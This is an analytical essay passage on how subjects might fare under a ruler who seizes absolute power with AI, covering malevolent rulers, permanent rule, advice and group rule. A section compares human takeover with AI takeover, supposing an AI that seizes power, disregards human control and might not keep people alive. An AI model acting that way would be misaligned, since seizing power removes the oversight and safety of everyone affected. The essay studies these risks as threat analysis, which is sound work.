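Rich subjects could still lack liberty, since a ruler could give every family a mansion and forbid them to leave it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill suggests that a future dictator might not need to watch his subjects, because technology could let him design new generations to approve of him. Those generations might be very satisfied with their lives, but that would no longer be evidence that he treated them well.

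Wealth does not protect people from cruelty either, because torture takes few resources and a ruler can be generous to most people while hating a few. The study of ideological fanaticism includes a survey of attitudes to punishment in six countries. Some respondents supported creating a system of extreme, eternal punishment, said the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and thought at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. This group made up 11 to 14 percent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

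One percent of humanity is more than 80 million people. The survey probably exaggerates the danger, since agreeing with a statement about hell is much easier than ordering torture. The researchers also analysed only 1,084 of the 3,082 people, those who met their inclusion criteria. But the answers suggest that someone can wish most people well and still want to do terrible things to the rest.

The ruler would also decide how to use the other 99 percent of output, which might go to medical research or to weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people might create digital servants with bad lives if doing so benefited the servants' owners. If such beings could suffer and greatly outnumbered humans, their treatment could matter more than everything the ruler did for human subjects.

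### Who is likely to seize absolute power

The argument from abundance would be more reassuring if rulers were a random sample of humanity. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that malevolent people often rise to power. By malevolence they mean high levels of four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism, the manipulation of others for one's own ends
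- narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance
- psychopathy, which includes callousness and a lack of guilt
- sadism, or pleasure in other people's pain

People with these traits tend to want power more. They also have an advantage where winning it requires betrayal or murder.

Selection of this kind can make a rare trait common among rulers. Suppose that 1 person in 100 is malevolent, and that malevolent people are ten times as likely as others to try to seize power and three times as likely to succeed if they try. They would then make up about 23 percent of those who seize power.

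Some evidence about living politicians fits this account. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (2020) used ratings by more than 1,800 scholars to compare 157 candidates in elections held between 2016 and 2019. Fourteen were leaders whom observers often call autocratic, such as Vladimir Putin and Viktor Orbán. These 14 averaged 3.05 for psychopathy on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.15 for the other candidates, and also scored higher on narcissism and Machiavellianism.

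These ratings have the usual weakness that the scholars knew the leaders' reputations, which were also why the researchers had picked the 14. The scholars leaned slightly to the left, while all 14 leaders were on the right. The gap in psychopathy ratings was only about half as large when the 14 were compared with other right-wing candidates, who averaged 2.55. All 14 had competed in elections, so the comparison is of little use for judging people who take power by force.

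Althaus and Baumann admit that the link between malevolent leaders and atrocities may not be causal. Historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm, and political instability or extreme ideologies may matter more than personality. They reply that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm. This comparison supports the idea that individual leaders matter, but Stalin's successors also had different fears and incentives, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personality.

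AI might change which people succeed in seizing power. Seizing it with machines would require less personal violence than Stalin's rise did, so less ruthless people might manage it. But it would also require fewer allies, and allies sometimes reject a leader who frightens them, though they often fail to notice the danger. Churchill, for example, said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler but that he himself was not wrong to trust Stalin.

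### When one bad ruler could last forever

A malevolent ruler would do more harm if death no longer ended his rule. If one ruler in ten is cruel and each rules for 20 years, subjects can expect about 100 years of cruelty over 1,000 years, spread over several reigns with chances to recover in between. If a single ruler lasts the whole 1,000 years, they will most likely see no cruelty, but they have a one in ten chance of 1,000 years of it.

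The expected number of cruel years is the same in both cases, so permanence alone makes the gamble more extreme but no worse on average. Permanence does make the average worse if power tends to corrupt, since a kind ruler would have 1,000 years in which to change, or if people learn from bad reigns how to prevent the next one.

### Human rulers compared with AI

Davidson tentatively thinks it would be worse for a human to take over the world with AI's help than for an AI to take over on its own.

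His first reason is that the AI models of early 2025 were kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness, whereas developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can monitor it far more closely. But if an AI seized power, its training would have failed. Davidson replies that the failure might be limited, because whether an AI takes over depends mainly on its respect for laws and other people's control. It could lack that respect and still want mostly good things.

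Humans who seize power are also a selected group, and Davidson thinks they are more likely than AI to act from sadism or revenge. He raises the strongest objection to his view himself. Developers increasingly train AI on tasks such as programming, with automatic rewards for success, and this may teach it to value efficiency more than kindness. Such an AI might use the world's resources for something of no value to people.

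A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong recalls that several people who had considered the question earlier thought a human takeover would probably be better. Davidson is also comparing the value of the whole future, not the welfare of people alive at the time. A human dictator would almost certainly want some other people to survive, while an AI that was indifferent to people might not keep any alive, so existing subjects could fare worse under that AI than under a fairly selfish human.

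### Whether advice could improve a ruler

A ruler's values may change after the ruler takes power. AI advisers could correct factual mistakes, point out contradictions and present the best arguments against the ruler's views. Some readers of early drafts of "Better Futures" thought even a world dictator would have a good chance of discovering what is truly good and acting on it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their aims but seldom whether those aims are wrong. A ruler could do the same with AI. Even a ruler who asked for honest moral advice might not follow it, just as someone may buy their partner a birthday present while suspecting that years of ethical reflection would lead them to give the money to strangers.

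They also argue that reflection might lead different people to different conclusions. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so strange that a ruler who learned them would not want to act on them. If there are none, there is little reason to expect people who start with different values to end up agreeing. MacAskill adds that much moral progress has come from open debate, in which people had to justify themselves to their opponents, and a dictator would never have to do that. Fanatics may treat reconsidering their beliefs as a betrayal.

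These are good reasons to doubt that a dictator would create a nearly ideal world, which is what MacAskill and Moorhouse mean by success. MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve only 5 to 10 percent of its possible value. A ruler could fall that far short and still leave everyone healthy, free and rich. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the scale behind such estimates starts at zero, although some futures would have negative value.

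Decent treatment of subjects requires much less moral insight. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people with very different worldviews already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy. Good advice would help most when a ruler harms subjects because of a factual mistake, and least when the ruler understands the harm and wants it. Sultan Said, for example, thought that educating Omanis was dangerous, and better evidence might have changed his mind.

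### One ruler or a small group

A group could be safer than one ruler because its members' values might balance out. If n rulers have independent values and policy follows the average, the standard deviation of policy is

σ / √n

where σ is the standard deviation of individual rulers' values. With nine rulers, the spread is a third of what it would be with one, so extremely cruel policies are much less likely, and so are extremely kind ones.

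The people who seize power together are unlikely to have independent values. If the struggle for power favours the ruthless, all nine may be ruthless, and averaging their values does not make policy kinder. A leader may also have chosen the others because they agreed with him. If the correlation between any two members' values is ρ, the spread becomes

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If ρ is 0.5, nine rulers reduce the spread by only about a quarter, and adding more rulers could never reduce it by more than 29 percent. One ruler may also come to dominate the others, as Stalin did.

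A group might also have an advantage because its members could agree to pay for things they all value a little. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) compares ways of dividing $100 trillion among people who each value a dollar spent on private projects 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on a shared good, such as new flourishing societies. A single ruler spends nothing on the shared good. If 10 billion people divide the money equally and agree to contribute together, they spend $99 trillion on it, because for every dollar one person contributes, the group contributes $10 billion in total.

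In the same model, nine rulers who agreed to contribute together would each get only $9 of shared spending for every dollar they gave. They would pay for the shared good only if each valued private spending less than nine times as much as shared spending, so a small group behaves much more like a dictator than like a whole population. But one ruler would leave more for others than nine would if each ruler wanted one palace and would give everything else away.

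Groups do not have to average their values, however, and one kind member might be enough to meet the subjects' needs. If nine rulers divided output equally in the example of abundance, each would control 111 times what all the subjects needed. A member who gave away a tenth of that would leave subjects with 11 times what they needed. If each member independently had a 50 percent chance of being that generous, there would be a 99.8 percent chance that at least one was.

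By the same arithmetic, if each of the nine members has a one in ten chance of being cruel, the chance that at least one is cruel is 61 percent. A cruel member could also threaten to hurt subjects unless a kind one handed over resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this kind of extortion could destroy much of the value of a shared future. Subjects would be safest if any member could help them but nobody could harm them without the consent of all nine. For that rule to work, the rulers would need the power to stop one another from breaking it, so each would again face a constraint.
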